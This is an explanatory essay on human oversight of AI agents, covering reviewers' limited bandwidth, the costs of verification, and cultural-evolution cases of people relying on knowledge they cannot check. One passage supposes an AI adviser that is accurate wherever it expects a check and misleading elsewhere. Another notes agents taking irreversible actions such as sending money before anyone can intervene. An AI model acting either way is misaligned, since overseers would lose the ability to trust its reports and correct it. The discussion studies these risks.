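# Delegating human thinking to tools and advisers, and what limited bandwidth means for human oversight of AI

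## What is being delegated, and what does oversight ask of a person?

Delegation means letting a tool, a person or a machine do a piece of thinking, then acting on the result without redoing the work. A shopper who accepts the total on the till delegates the adding, and a patient who takes the tablets a doctor chose delegates much more of the thinking. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for moving mental work, such as remembering or calculating, onto something outside the head. When people delegate to an AI system, human oversight means that someone checks what the system does and corrects or stops it when it goes wrong. The overseer is that person, together with any aids they use. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires people to oversee high-risk systems. Oversight is difficult because AI systems increasingly work faster than their overseers and draw on more knowledge.

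The difficulty is greatest with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, with little or no prompting between steps. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts an agent with a process, which is a running program: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent works out its steps as it goes, using the goal, what it observes and what it has stored, whereas a programmer fixes the steps of an ordinary program beforehand.

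On the team that builds Kiro, an agent product of Amazon's cloud division AWS, a single engineer may have as many as 50 agents running at once, as Doerrfeld reports in *One engineer, 50 agents* (2026). The agents plan, write code, review it, fix it and submit it for merging into the shared code. A rough sum gives an idea of the volume. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a test report on Anthropic's strongest public model, gives an output speed of 103 tokens a second, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Assume three-quarters of a word to a token, and 50 agents writing for an hour without a pause: they produce about 14 million words. An engineer who reads 240 words a minute, eight hours a day for 21 working days, and does nothing else, gets through about 2.4 million. Real agents do pause, to run tests or to wait for other programs, but they need to write for only eleven minutes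 of the hour to outrun the engineer's month. (Much of what they write is working notes that nobody may ever need to read, which matters later.)

Other groups are busier. Anush Elangovan, a vice president at the chipmaker AMD, runs 10 to 12 agents and produces 250,000 lines of code a week, according to *250,000 Lines of Code/Week* (Bronsdon, 2026). Reading all of it in a forty-hour week would require a pace of more than a hundred lines a minute. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September (Anthropic, 2026). In January the company Cursor described an attempt to build a web browser from scratch, in which agents wrote more than a million lines in close to a week. According to the company's account, as relayed by Fortune (2026), they did this without human guidance. The project's engineer told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents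 were running at the peak, making thousands of commits (saved batches of changes) an hour.

Delegating to agents still leaves work for the person. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, told Doerrfeld that engineers now decide what to build, split the work so that agents don't interfere with each other, and make sure the results are right. They also sort decisions by how hard they are to undo. Kam's team adds optional extensions freely but takes more time to decide how the product handles memory, because users will come to rely on it.

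### The argument from tools and the argument from bandwidth

Those who think the engineer is in charge of those 50 agents can argue that people have always thought with outside help. A merchant trusts the ledger, a captain trusts the chart, and a minister signs papers that civil servants drafted from reports the minister has not read. None of them redoes the work, yet people still consider the captain to be steering the ship. On this view, an AI system is one more aid, stronger than earlier ones, and it can also help the engineer read what the agents produce. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, describes having coding agents sort a queue of proposed changes. Bronsdon goes further in *My Robot Army* (2026), having given up reading code altogether. Bronsdon sets the task and its constraints, has one model check the evidence that other agents produce, and questions that model about the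 exceptions. Bronsdon would still have people read code on which lives depend.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition supports the argument from tools, because a manager who has read none of the code could still be in control, provided that the right software keeps coming out. That is a large proviso, and Chin and colleagues attach several conditions to it, including a working way to sense what is happening and respond.

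To oversee a system, a person must take in enough about it to notice errors, and do so soon enough to act. The bandwidth argument is that people take in information, decide and respond at a limited rate. Starting another ten agents increases the output to be checked but not that rate, so the share of the work that the person examines shrinks until approval is a formality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and adds that it can set in long before anything visibly fails. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues in legal terms that meaningful oversight requires people to be able to monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, which is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another.

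The worry that overseers know too little is separate from the worry that they are too slow, though the two often appear together. An overseer who is merely slow could in principle catch up, given a pause or more colleagues, but one who cannot tell a sound proof from an unsound one may read every line and still not know whether to accept it.

Defenders of the argument from tools and the argument from bandwidth can agree on most of the facts, including that reading is slow and that nobody ever thought alone. They disagree about whether an aid that pursues a goal is enough like a ledger for the history of tools to apply. Foster observes that engineers can inspect and test a fixed procedure before they use it, whereas an agent's plan does not exist until the agent is at work. But a human adviser's plan does not exist in advance either, and people have long employed advisers. The reply is that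 human advisers work at human speed. The two sides also disagree about whether the overseer's own aids can filter information without dropping the part that mattered.

### Storage, calculation, judgement and aims

How much a person gives up by delegating depends on what they delegate. They give up the least when they delegate storage. Someone who writes an appointment in a diary can open it and check. Calculation applies a settled rule, so anyone who follows the rule correctly gets the same answer. A user can test a calculator on sums with known answers, then trust it on the rest, while still deciding which sums are worth doing.

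A task requires judgement when the person delegating it cannot write down in advance a procedure that gives the right answer. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026), a first-person account of managing many coding agents at a hedge fund, gives an example. The author wanted the company's name to follow any Japanese stock ticker, since few people know that 7974 is Nintendo. A table of tickers and names is storage, and looking up an entry is simple calculation. But whether a 7974 in the middle of a sentence is a ticker, an account number or a quantity of shares depends on what the sentence is about, and until recently that was hard to automate. The author now leaves it to the agents. Judgements range from small ones like this to whether a tumour needs surgery.

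Choosing aims means deciding what is worth pursuing. People who give an agent orders still delegate some of this choice, because orders are incomplete. If an engineer asks for a faster payment page without saying how much security to trade for speed, the agent will decide. Foster lists the questions this raises: who may create or change a goal, whether an agent may set subgoals, and which limits those subgoals inherit. Chin and colleagues distinguish instrumental goals, which people pursue as means to something else, from terminal goals, which they pursue for their own sake. A person can hand over many instrumental goals and keep the terminal ones.

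Cursor's browser project shows how small the person's part can be. Lin describes the set-up in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. People set the goal of building a browser. Planner agents explored the code and created tasks, sometimes appointing other planners for particular areas. Worker agents did the tasks, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decided whether to continue. People had delegated storage, calculation, most of the judgement and all the lesser goals to the machines.

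### What an overseer has to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its workings, its output or the way people use it create a risk. The paper describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer watches, assesses the risk, decides, acts, and watches again. Monitoring involves two jobs that need different information: noticing that something is wrong and judging a particular result. Intervening, the third job, means stopping or correcting the system. The loop also needs a goal, so the fourth job is setting goals and resetting them as things change, which Chin and colleagues count as part of being in control.

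Setting a goal mostly sends information from the person to the machine, and the message can be very short. The Kalzumeus Software author told the agents in a sentence or two that many small changes carry overhead and that they should batch quick fixes every few hours. This changed how all of them worked. To give a good instruction, though, the person must know what they want, what is feasible, what resources it will take and who else depends on the result. They must also set limits because, as Foster points out, an agent that can delete a database does not necessarily have the authority to do so. To revise the goal, the person also needs to know how the last one turned out.

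Noticing a problem requires much less detail than people tend to assume, but it has to be the right detail. The overseer needs a signal that changes when things go wrong, a sense of what normal looks like, and enough warning to act. A smoke alarm, for example, gives a useful warning without identifying what is burning. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as signal detection and ask whether the cue is available, and whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. A cue isn't properly available if it arrives late or in pieces across several systems. Cues that people can game are no better, so Doerrfeld recommends tracking how often engineers have to roll back a change or repeat an instruction, rather than how many lines are written.

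To judge a result, the overseer needs the result itself, a standard, and evidence of whether the result meets that standard. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who sees only the tool's probability score can do little but accept it, while one who also sees the scan and is trained to read it can disagree.

A command to stop is short, but the overseer has to know which controls work, how much time is left, and what will break if the system halts halfway through. Correcting the system also requires diagnosing the problem. The overseer needs permission as well. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the person has the authority and skill to act, and whether any useful action is available at that moment. Sometimes no useful action is available. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail with agents,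 since an agent may already have done something irreversible, such as sending money.

In practice, oversight often falls to the person who wanted the work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a user who must get on with a task while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices, weighing the safety of its steps and foreseeing the consequences. People are known to do badly at this combination. An organisation can divide this work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct single outputs as they appear from those who study the system's behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign it, and from compliance officers who enforce the rules. Those who study the system over time may never see an individual output, so reading speed limits them in a different way.

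### Bits, bandwidth and channel capacity

The information an overseer needs, or can handle, can be measured in bits. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) equally likely objects. A good question splits the remaining objects in half, so the first answer leaves 524,288, the second leaves 262,144, and the twentieth leaves one. Each of these answers supplies one bit, so identifying the object takes 20 bits. In general, picking one object out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits.

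A poor question earns less. "Is it Napoleon's hat?", asked at the start, will almost certainly get a no that rules out one object in a million. If the chance of a yes is p, the answer carries on average

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits,

which reaches 1 only when p is one half. For the hat it comes to about 0.00002. The same formula applies to an overseer who approves 99 of every 100 requests from an agent. Each click carries about 0.08 bits, because anyone could nearly always have guessed it. Bits measure how far an answer narrows things down and have nothing to do with its importance. One bit is enough to shut down a power station.

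Bandwidth here means the amount of usable information that can pass to or from a person in a given time. A player who answers one well-chosen question every five seconds in this game conveys 0.2 bits a second, however much the player is thinking. Experimenters have measured such rates in many tasks.

Now suppose the players talk over a bad line that reverses one answer in ten at random, and the questioner can't tell which. Each answer now carries at most 1 − H(0.1) bits, or about 0.53, so identifying the object reliably takes about 38 answers instead of 20, with the extra answers used to check the others. The limit of 0.53 bits per answer is the channel capacity, the greatest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that suitable coding can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below the capacity, and that no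 coding can do so above it.

Both sides can use the game. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one plan out of a million in less than two minutes, which looks like a lot of control for very little bandwidth. But someone has to lay out the plans and choose questions that separate them by what the player cares about. If nobody asks about safety, the player can't express a preference for it.

### Why checking can cost less than producing

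Verification is checking whether a result is right, which can take much less work than producing it. For example, someone looking by hand for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone who is given the answer, 83 times 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference grows with the length of the search. Finding one combination among a million may take a million tries, while testing a proposed combination takes one.

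How much work checking saves depends on the claim. If someone merely asserts that 8,053 has no such factors, a checker who uses the same method must repeat all 24 divisions. Both situations occur in software. Anyone can confirm that a program has a fault by running an input that makes it crash. Confirming that a program has no faults may take as much work as writing it did. For an essay or a business plan, there may be no agreed test at all.

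A person can fall behind when checking a machine's work, even if checking takes far less effort than doing the work themselves. Osmani argues that code review kept pace for decades because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph, so the reviewer can't keep up.

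## Has human intelligence always depended on tools and other people?

An engineer who approves code faster than anyone could read it is relying on work they haven't checked and perhaps couldn't have done. Anthropologists who study cultural evolution, the way skills and customs change as people copy them from one another, think nearly everyone has always relied on others like this. In their view, a person's own brain accounts for only part of what they can do, and the rest comes from other people, most of them long dead. If they are right, acting on reasoning one can't follow is an ordinary part of human life, which supports the argument from tools. How much it supports that argument depends on what made inherited skills safe to rely on, and whether the same is true of an AI system.

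### Children and apes

According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, children acquire most of their later abilities by learning from other people. Before they go to school, they should therefore be about as good as apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with others. If humans simply have bigger brains that do everything better, a small child should instead beat an ape at every kind of mental task.

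Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested both predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each of them took 16 kinds of task, which needed three to five hours spread over several days. In the physical tasks they kept track of a reward as it moved between hiding places, picked the larger of two quantities, or used a stick to reach something. In the social tasks they followed someone's gaze, worked out what a person was trying and failing to do, or watched a person solve a problem and then had a go themselves. These were some of the scores, as percentages of correct responses:

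| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following a gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |

Much of the children's social lead over the chimpanzees comes from copying, which was tested with a single task of three trials. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still large. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* cites similar results for bonobos.

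The apes were tested by experimenters of another species, which might have put them off. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign of this, and that the apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did. The children also beat both ape species on three physical tasks that involved working out a cause, such as the noise task, which is a harder problem for the hypothesis. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the special human skill may be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who talked and pointed things out to them, so the scores don't show how much of the social skill was inborn. They do show that a child who is no better than a chimpanzee at following a moving reward can already learn from a demonstration that nearly every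 chimpanzee fails to learn from.

### Explorers who starved among people who ate well

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) ask readers to imagine being marooned on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. To eat, they must catch a seal. An Inuit hunter looks for a hole that seals keep open in the sea ice, in a place where snow will muffle footsteps. The hunter opens the hole, smells it to check that a seal still uses it, feels out its shape with a curved piece of antler, covers it again with snow and leaves a bit of down over a small gap. When the down moves, perhaps hours later, the hunter drives a harpoon blindly into the hole. The harpoon has a detachable head on a line of braided sinew, which somebody had to know how to make. There are no trees, so cooking the seal requires a lamp carved from soapstone that burns seal fat.

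In 1846 ice trapped the two ships of Sir John Franklin's expedition near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Franklin was an experienced Arctic traveller and had brought a large library and enough food for three years. When the food ran short the crews set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, and perhaps also lead poisoning from their tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen, who spent two winters there from 1903, went to the Netsilik to learn how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. He then completed the Northwest Passage that Franklin had been looking for.

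Boyd and colleagues treat such disasters as natural experiments. The comparison between Franklin and Amundsen is imperfect, because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six. Even expert hunters might have failed to feed Franklin's crews, since the Inuit of that region lived in small groups. But there are many similar stories. *Cultural evolution* (2015) adds Burke and Wills, whose expedition failed in the Australian outback despite extensive preparation. Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) includes others, such as a party in Alabama who would all have died, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), if local people hadn't captured and enslaved them. The explorers were no less intelligent than the people around them, but they lacked knowledge that nobody could reconstruct in a year or two while hungry, though Amundsen learned enough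 of it by asking.

### Cassava and the reasons people don't know

Henrich's best-known example concerns people who, presumably unlike the seal hunter, don't know what each step of their method is for. Cassava, also called manioc, is a South American root crop, and its bitter varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid for a drink, leave the solids to stand for two days, and then bake them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this.

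Suppose one of them wondered whether all this work was necessary and just boiled the roots. The bitterness would go and nobody would be sick that week, so she would reasonably conclude that the quick method worked. Years later her family would develop swollen necks or nerve damage, and nobody would connect their illness with the change in cooking. Henrich calls a procedure like the full one causally opaque, meaning that a person can't readily work out what its steps do or which ones matter. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* reports that when people who follow the full procedure are asked why, they answer that it is their culture and don't mention cyanide.

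Portuguese traders took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century, but not the procedure for detoxifying it. Some African communities have since developed effective methods, but chronic poisoning is still a problem there. Similarly, Mexicans soaked maize in a solution of burnt, ground-up seashells, which prevents a vitamin deficiency, but Europeans and Americans skipped this step for four hundred years. According to Slate Star Codex, the official American figures are three million people ill and up to 100,000 dead before scientists worked out in 1937 which vitamins were involved.

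In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin question whether the cassava story proves that people copy tradition blindly, as some readers of Henrich concluded. They suspected a simpler explanation and wrote to Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose team had measured the cyanide at each stage. Dufour replied that the last step, letting the mixture stand, gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often remarked on how well a particular woman's bread had turned out. This step, which had seemed mysterious, takes two days but almost no effort. The most laborious steps noticeably remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have learned to like sour bread because they had always eaten it, and suggest offering bread made with and without the last step to people from other cultures.

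Their explanation makes the cooks look more sensible, but it doesn't mean they know any more about cyanide. A cook can taste the bread every day, but she can't check whether it is safe. Tasting is a workable kind of oversight as long as bread that tastes good also happens to be safe. If someone sold her a powder that made fresh dough taste sour, the bread would pass her test and could slowly poison her family.

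*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that a person who copies a technique without knowing why it works can't adapt it when circumstances change. Something like this happened in Mozambique in 1981, according to an account by the doctor Hans Rosling that a reader cited in reply to Mercier and Morin. Everyone knew that cassava needed three days' processing, but because everyone did it, nobody had seen the illness it prevented. Then the harvest failed, the government offered record prices for processed cassava, and poor farmers sold all of theirs. They came home hungry and ate roots straight from the field, and some of them were paralysed.

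People have also handed over judgements to things that couldn't judge. Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose where to look for caribou by heating a caribou's shoulder blade over hot coals and reading the cracks as a map. Hunters who keep returning to where they last succeeded become predictable, and the animals can learn to avoid them. Henrich suggests that the cracks, which were more or less random, kept the hunters from becoming predictable. Showing that the ritual helped would require comparing hunting parties that used the bones with parties that didn't.

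### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment, run in Lille, that tested whether people can improve a technique without understanding it. Students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Only two things affected its speed. Weights near the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start.

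The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and every student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth, when the highest possible was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.6 right answers and the last 4.5, so understanding had not improved along the chains.

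In a second set of chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the first set. Only six of the 56 students who received a theory got one that covered both factors. Those who received a theory about the weights' distance from the axle built balanced wheels. They did better on the questions about distance but worse on those about uneven wheels, because the partly correct theory had kept them from gaining the experience with uneven wheels that would have completed it.

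A team in Lyon found a flaw in the test, which one of its members describes in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Students could answer "no difference" for any pair, but that answer was always wrong. Anyone who assumed that the three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time. The Lyon team built their own wheel, removed that option and lengthened the test. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

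Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. The wheels again got faster, and participants' written theories improved over the first four generations. Better theories went with faster wheels, but scores on the choose-a-wheel test were not related to either. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong thing, since participants had practised building wheels, not comparing them. They also doubt that the experiment reveals much about prehistory. Participants moved the weights through a computer and often didn't notice at first that there was a real wheel in front of them. They were educated, had been taught the laws of physics at school, and did not depend on the result for food.

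Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, accepts another limit, which is that the wheel has a best arrangement, and once a chain of people finds it they cannot improve the wheel further. Derex calls this kind of improvement optimisation, and distinguishes it from making use of a new natural effect. Nineteenth-century bicycle makers, for instance, kept enlarging the front wheel so that each turn of the pedals took the rider further, until the machines were dangerously unstable. An even larger wheel would not have solved this problem, but the chain drive did, because it separated the size of the wheel from the speed of the bicycle.

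The claim that tools improve with no growth in understanding now looks too strong, even for a wheel with four weights. There is some evidence outside the laboratory for a weaker claim, that tools can improve without full understanding. A study of the Hadza, foragers who hunt with bows, examined what skilled bow-makers knew about the mechanics of their bows. *Cultural evolution* (2021) sums up the results as suggesting that sophisticated technology can evolve "without complete causal understanding". Someone who directs a machine with a partial and somewhat wrong idea of how it works is therefore doing something people have done before, at least when they are adjusting a known design and can measure the result.

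### The collective brain and Tasmania

If knowledge accumulates across many people, the number of people and the contact between them should matter. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich call this the collective brain. They argue that inventions come mainly from combining existing ideas, making small improvements and benefiting from lucky mistakes, so a large, well-connected population with varied ideas and accurate copying will invent more than a small one whose members are just as clever. Laboratory studies give this some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that techniques accumulate more readily in larger or partially connected groups, and when people can teach or talk.

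Henrich had put part of the idea into a mathematical model in 2004. Suppose that N people each try to copy the most skilled person in their group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. But copies vary, with a spread β, and occasionally somebody outdoes the teacher. The next generation then copies that person. If the variation follows a particular lopsided bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), the average skill changes in each generation by

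Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577).

Skill improves only when the group's size, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), and below that number it declines. If α is seven times β, the group needs about 616 people to keep the skill at its present level. For a slightly harder skill, with α eight times β, it needs about 1,674. A small group could therefore lose its difficult tools and keep its simple ones without anybody becoming less intelligent.

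Boyd and colleagues consider the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland the best-documented case of such a loss. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older, knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). They couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the fish that filled the local streams. They remembered that these tools had existed but couldn't make them. Migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools in about 1862. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew. The sudden death of teachers caused this loss, which fits the idea that a population holds knowledge collectively but doesn't test the formula about population size.

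Henrich applied the formula to Tasmania. Rising seas separated the island from mainland Australia roughly ten thousand years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler toolkit than mainland Australians. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians had once used bone tools and eaten fish. Henrich argues that the population was too small to keep the harder skills going.

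Critics question both the evidence and the model. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the complexity of foragers' tools depends on their environment, especially on how risky it is to get food, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for their way of life. People who can get plenty of seals and shellfish may have good reason to give up fishing. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that the model unrealistically assumes everyone can find and copy the best performer, and that comparisons of real societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of tools, but studies of hunter-gatherers have often found that environment predicts tools better. The claim that Tasmanians forgot how to make fire is also doubtful. Slate Star Codex repeats it, hedged with the word "seem", but Beth Gott argued in 2002 that it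 rests largely on early visitors not having recorded fire-making.

Tasmania is a single case in which isolation, population and environment all differed from the mainland, so it can't settle the question. But the broader idea doesn't depend on Tasmania. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes human culture as extending across many minds and generally impossible to recreate from scratch, and the Polar Inuit are good evidence for that.

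### A ship's bridge and a cockpit

Cultural evolution spreads thinking over generations, but a task can also be spread over several people and instruments at one moment. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins called this distributed cognition. His book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out the ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the bridge lined up landmarks in telescopic sights and read off the bearings. They passed these by telephone to a recorder, who wrote them in a log, and a plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship was where three lines crossed. The crew repeated this every few minutes.

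No one on the bridge did any trigonometry, because the people who made the chart had already done it. The sailors only had to read a scale, repeat a number or lay a ruler on paper. Navigating the ship took the whole arrangement of people and tools, and it would be misleading to attribute it to one sailor's mind. Some philosophers go further and say that such instruments can be part of a person's mind. Hutchins found something similar in airline cockpits. Safe landing speeds depend on an aircraft's weight, so before landing the crew look them up on a card and set small markers at those speeds around the edge of the speed dial. During the approach the pilots need only compare the needle with a marker, which is much easier than remembering a number.

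The bridge also had ways of catching mistakes. Three lines rarely meet at a single point, so a small triangle is normal, but a large one means somebody has misread or misheard something. Whoever plotted the lines had usually taken bearings earlier in their career and knew what mistakes bearing-takers make. These checks let the person in charge supervise others' work without repeating it. Most engineers who now supervise coding agents have a similar advantage because they have written plenty of code, but it may not last if their successors learn only to supervise.

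### Does this carry over to an AI adviser?

An adviser is a person or AI system whose judgement someone relies on because the adviser knows or sees more than they do. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies that, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use what others have learned. Sahin's *LLMs As Tools In The Continuum Of Human Cultural Evolution* likewise treats language models as tools that pass on accumulated knowledge and can help people add to it.

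This comparison fits some uses of language models very well. A person who asks a model how to process cassava is doing roughly what a Tukanoan girl does when she asks her mother, and a correct answer passes on a method that many generations have tried. The comparison is weaker when the model gives an answer that no one has tried, or acts on its own, because inherited aids had usually been tested over a long time, changed slowly, and mostly had no aims of their own.

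People could safely eat cassava without understanding how processing worked because the methods had been tested over thousands of years, as those who processed it badly fell ill or copied neighbours who did it better. Developers select language models differently. They train them on what people have written, then adjust them according to whether human raters or automatic tests approve of the answers, and a rater may approve of advice that would do harm if anyone followed it for ten years. Testing is faster than tradition. Engineers can run a program a million times in an afternoon and find faults that would take a village centuries to notice. This works for faults that show up quickly, but if the harm develops as slowly as cyanide poisoning from badly processed cassava, the developers may have replaced the model several times before anyone falls ill.

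A tool that changes slowly also gives people time to learn it. What a carpenter learned about chisels was useful for life, whereas what someone learns about a model's weaknesses this year may be only partly true of the next version. But a developer who finds a fault can correct it for every user within days, while good ways of processing cassava are still spreading across Africa after four centuries. Mistakes can spread to every user just as quickly. When neighbouring villages had different recipes, a bad one hurt only one village and could be compared with the others.

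Sahin worries that language models, which learn mostly from mainstream Western and English-language material, will make cultures more alike. Under Henrich's formula, that could matter even if the models are accurate. Suppose an AI adviser halves α, the amount people lose when they copy a skill, but also halves the variation β, because everyone learns from the same source. The number of people needed to maintain the skill would not change, but a population above that number would improve the skill only half as fast.

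The difference in aims may be the most serious. A chart can be wrong, but its mistakes don't serve anybody's purpose, so a navigator who checks it in several places learns something about how accurate the rest is. An adviser with its own aims could be accurate wherever it expected a check and misleading elsewhere. An AI system that only looks things up is more like the chart, while an agent that pursues a goal is more like the adviser, and the company selling it has goals too. People's learning habits offer little protection. Henrich argues that because it is hard to tell what makes someone successful, people tend to copy successful people in everything, which is why an insurance company pays the basketball player LeBron James to endorse it. An AI system that is brilliant at mathematics may similarly win undeserved trust on other subjects.

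Defenders of the argument from tools can fairly reply that people have relied for centuries on advisers with their own aims. Doctors want fees, officials want promotion and firms want profits, and many of them know far more than the people who depend on them. Delegation evidently doesn't require a disinterested adviser. But patients and clients have never relied on trust alone. A regulator can strike off a doctor, a customer can sue a firm, a minister can sack an official, and a patient with doubts can ask another doctor, although choosing between experts is itself difficult. Societies developed these protections by trial and error too, often after a scandal.

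Some of the safeguards people use with human advisers should also work for AI. A court can order the company that sells an AI adviser to pay damages, as it can with any other firm. A second opinion is harder to arrange. Doctors can judge one another because they have trained in the same subject and think at about the same speed. If no human expert can follow an AI system's reasoning, the second opinion may have to come from another AI system, perhaps one trained on much of the same text.

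## With good enough tools, could a person understand anything?

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks that with enough help people could follow any reasoning, including an AI system's. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he writes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be a machine that can think about anything a person can. If Deutsch is right, overseers who can't keep up with a machine lack only speed and memory, and better tools could in principle provide both.

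### Deutsch's argument

A phone can run a game written for a 1980s console by running a program that works out, step by step, what the console would have done. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that could do this for any other computer, given the right program and enough memory. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. It needs only a few basic operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving to the next, and a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can perform them all.

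Deutsch's argument goes from there to human minds:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. Any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other.
3. The human brain is universal, so it can run any program an AGI can run, unless it is too slow or runs out of memory.
4. Technology can make up both shortages. Whoever builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain has also built something people can use to speed up their own thinking.
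5. So no idea that an AGI can understand is permanently out of people's reach.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum mechanics is beyond an ape's. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* (2022), Deutsch replies that if grasping some idea required a special piece of brain that humans lack, an artificial device could do the same job by exchanging the same signals with the rest of the brain. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch also argues that anything people could not understand with any amount of computing power would be inexplicable altogether, and that believing in such things is like believing in the supernatural.

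Deutsch isn't arguing for supervising AGIs. He thinks nobody could prove in advance what an AGI will never think, and he wants people to raise one like a child and give it full rights. But his conclusion would be very useful to defenders of the argument from tools, since it implies that overseer and machine differ only in their equipment.

### Time and length

Deutsch concedes to Patel that some computations take too long for anyone to finish. His example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 30 cities there are 29!/2 routes, or about 4 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe. Programmers have cleverer methods than trying every route, but Deutsch's point is that some lists would take too long with any of them.

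That limit applies to an AGI as well as to a person. For oversight, the difference in speed between the two matters more. A language model that uses 100 billion stored numbers to produce each token multiplies by each number once and adds up the results, which takes about 200 billion operations. Someone who did one operation a second, without sleeping, would finish the first token after about 6,300 years. A person can run the program, as universality requires, but doing so would not help them supervise the model.

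Deutsch would give the person faster hardware. Patel doubts that anyone could expand human speed and memory so easily, and nobody has yet built a device that lets a person think at a computer's pace. An ordinary computer works separately and displays the result, which the user still has to take in at human speed.

An explanation may also be too long to take in. Someone reading 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.5 billion words in sixty years. The engineer's 50 agents, writing nonstop, would produce that many in about eight days. A defender of Deutsch can reply that good explanations are short. Newton's laws replaced long tables of planetary positions, and a programmer can use a sorting routine without remembering how it works inside.

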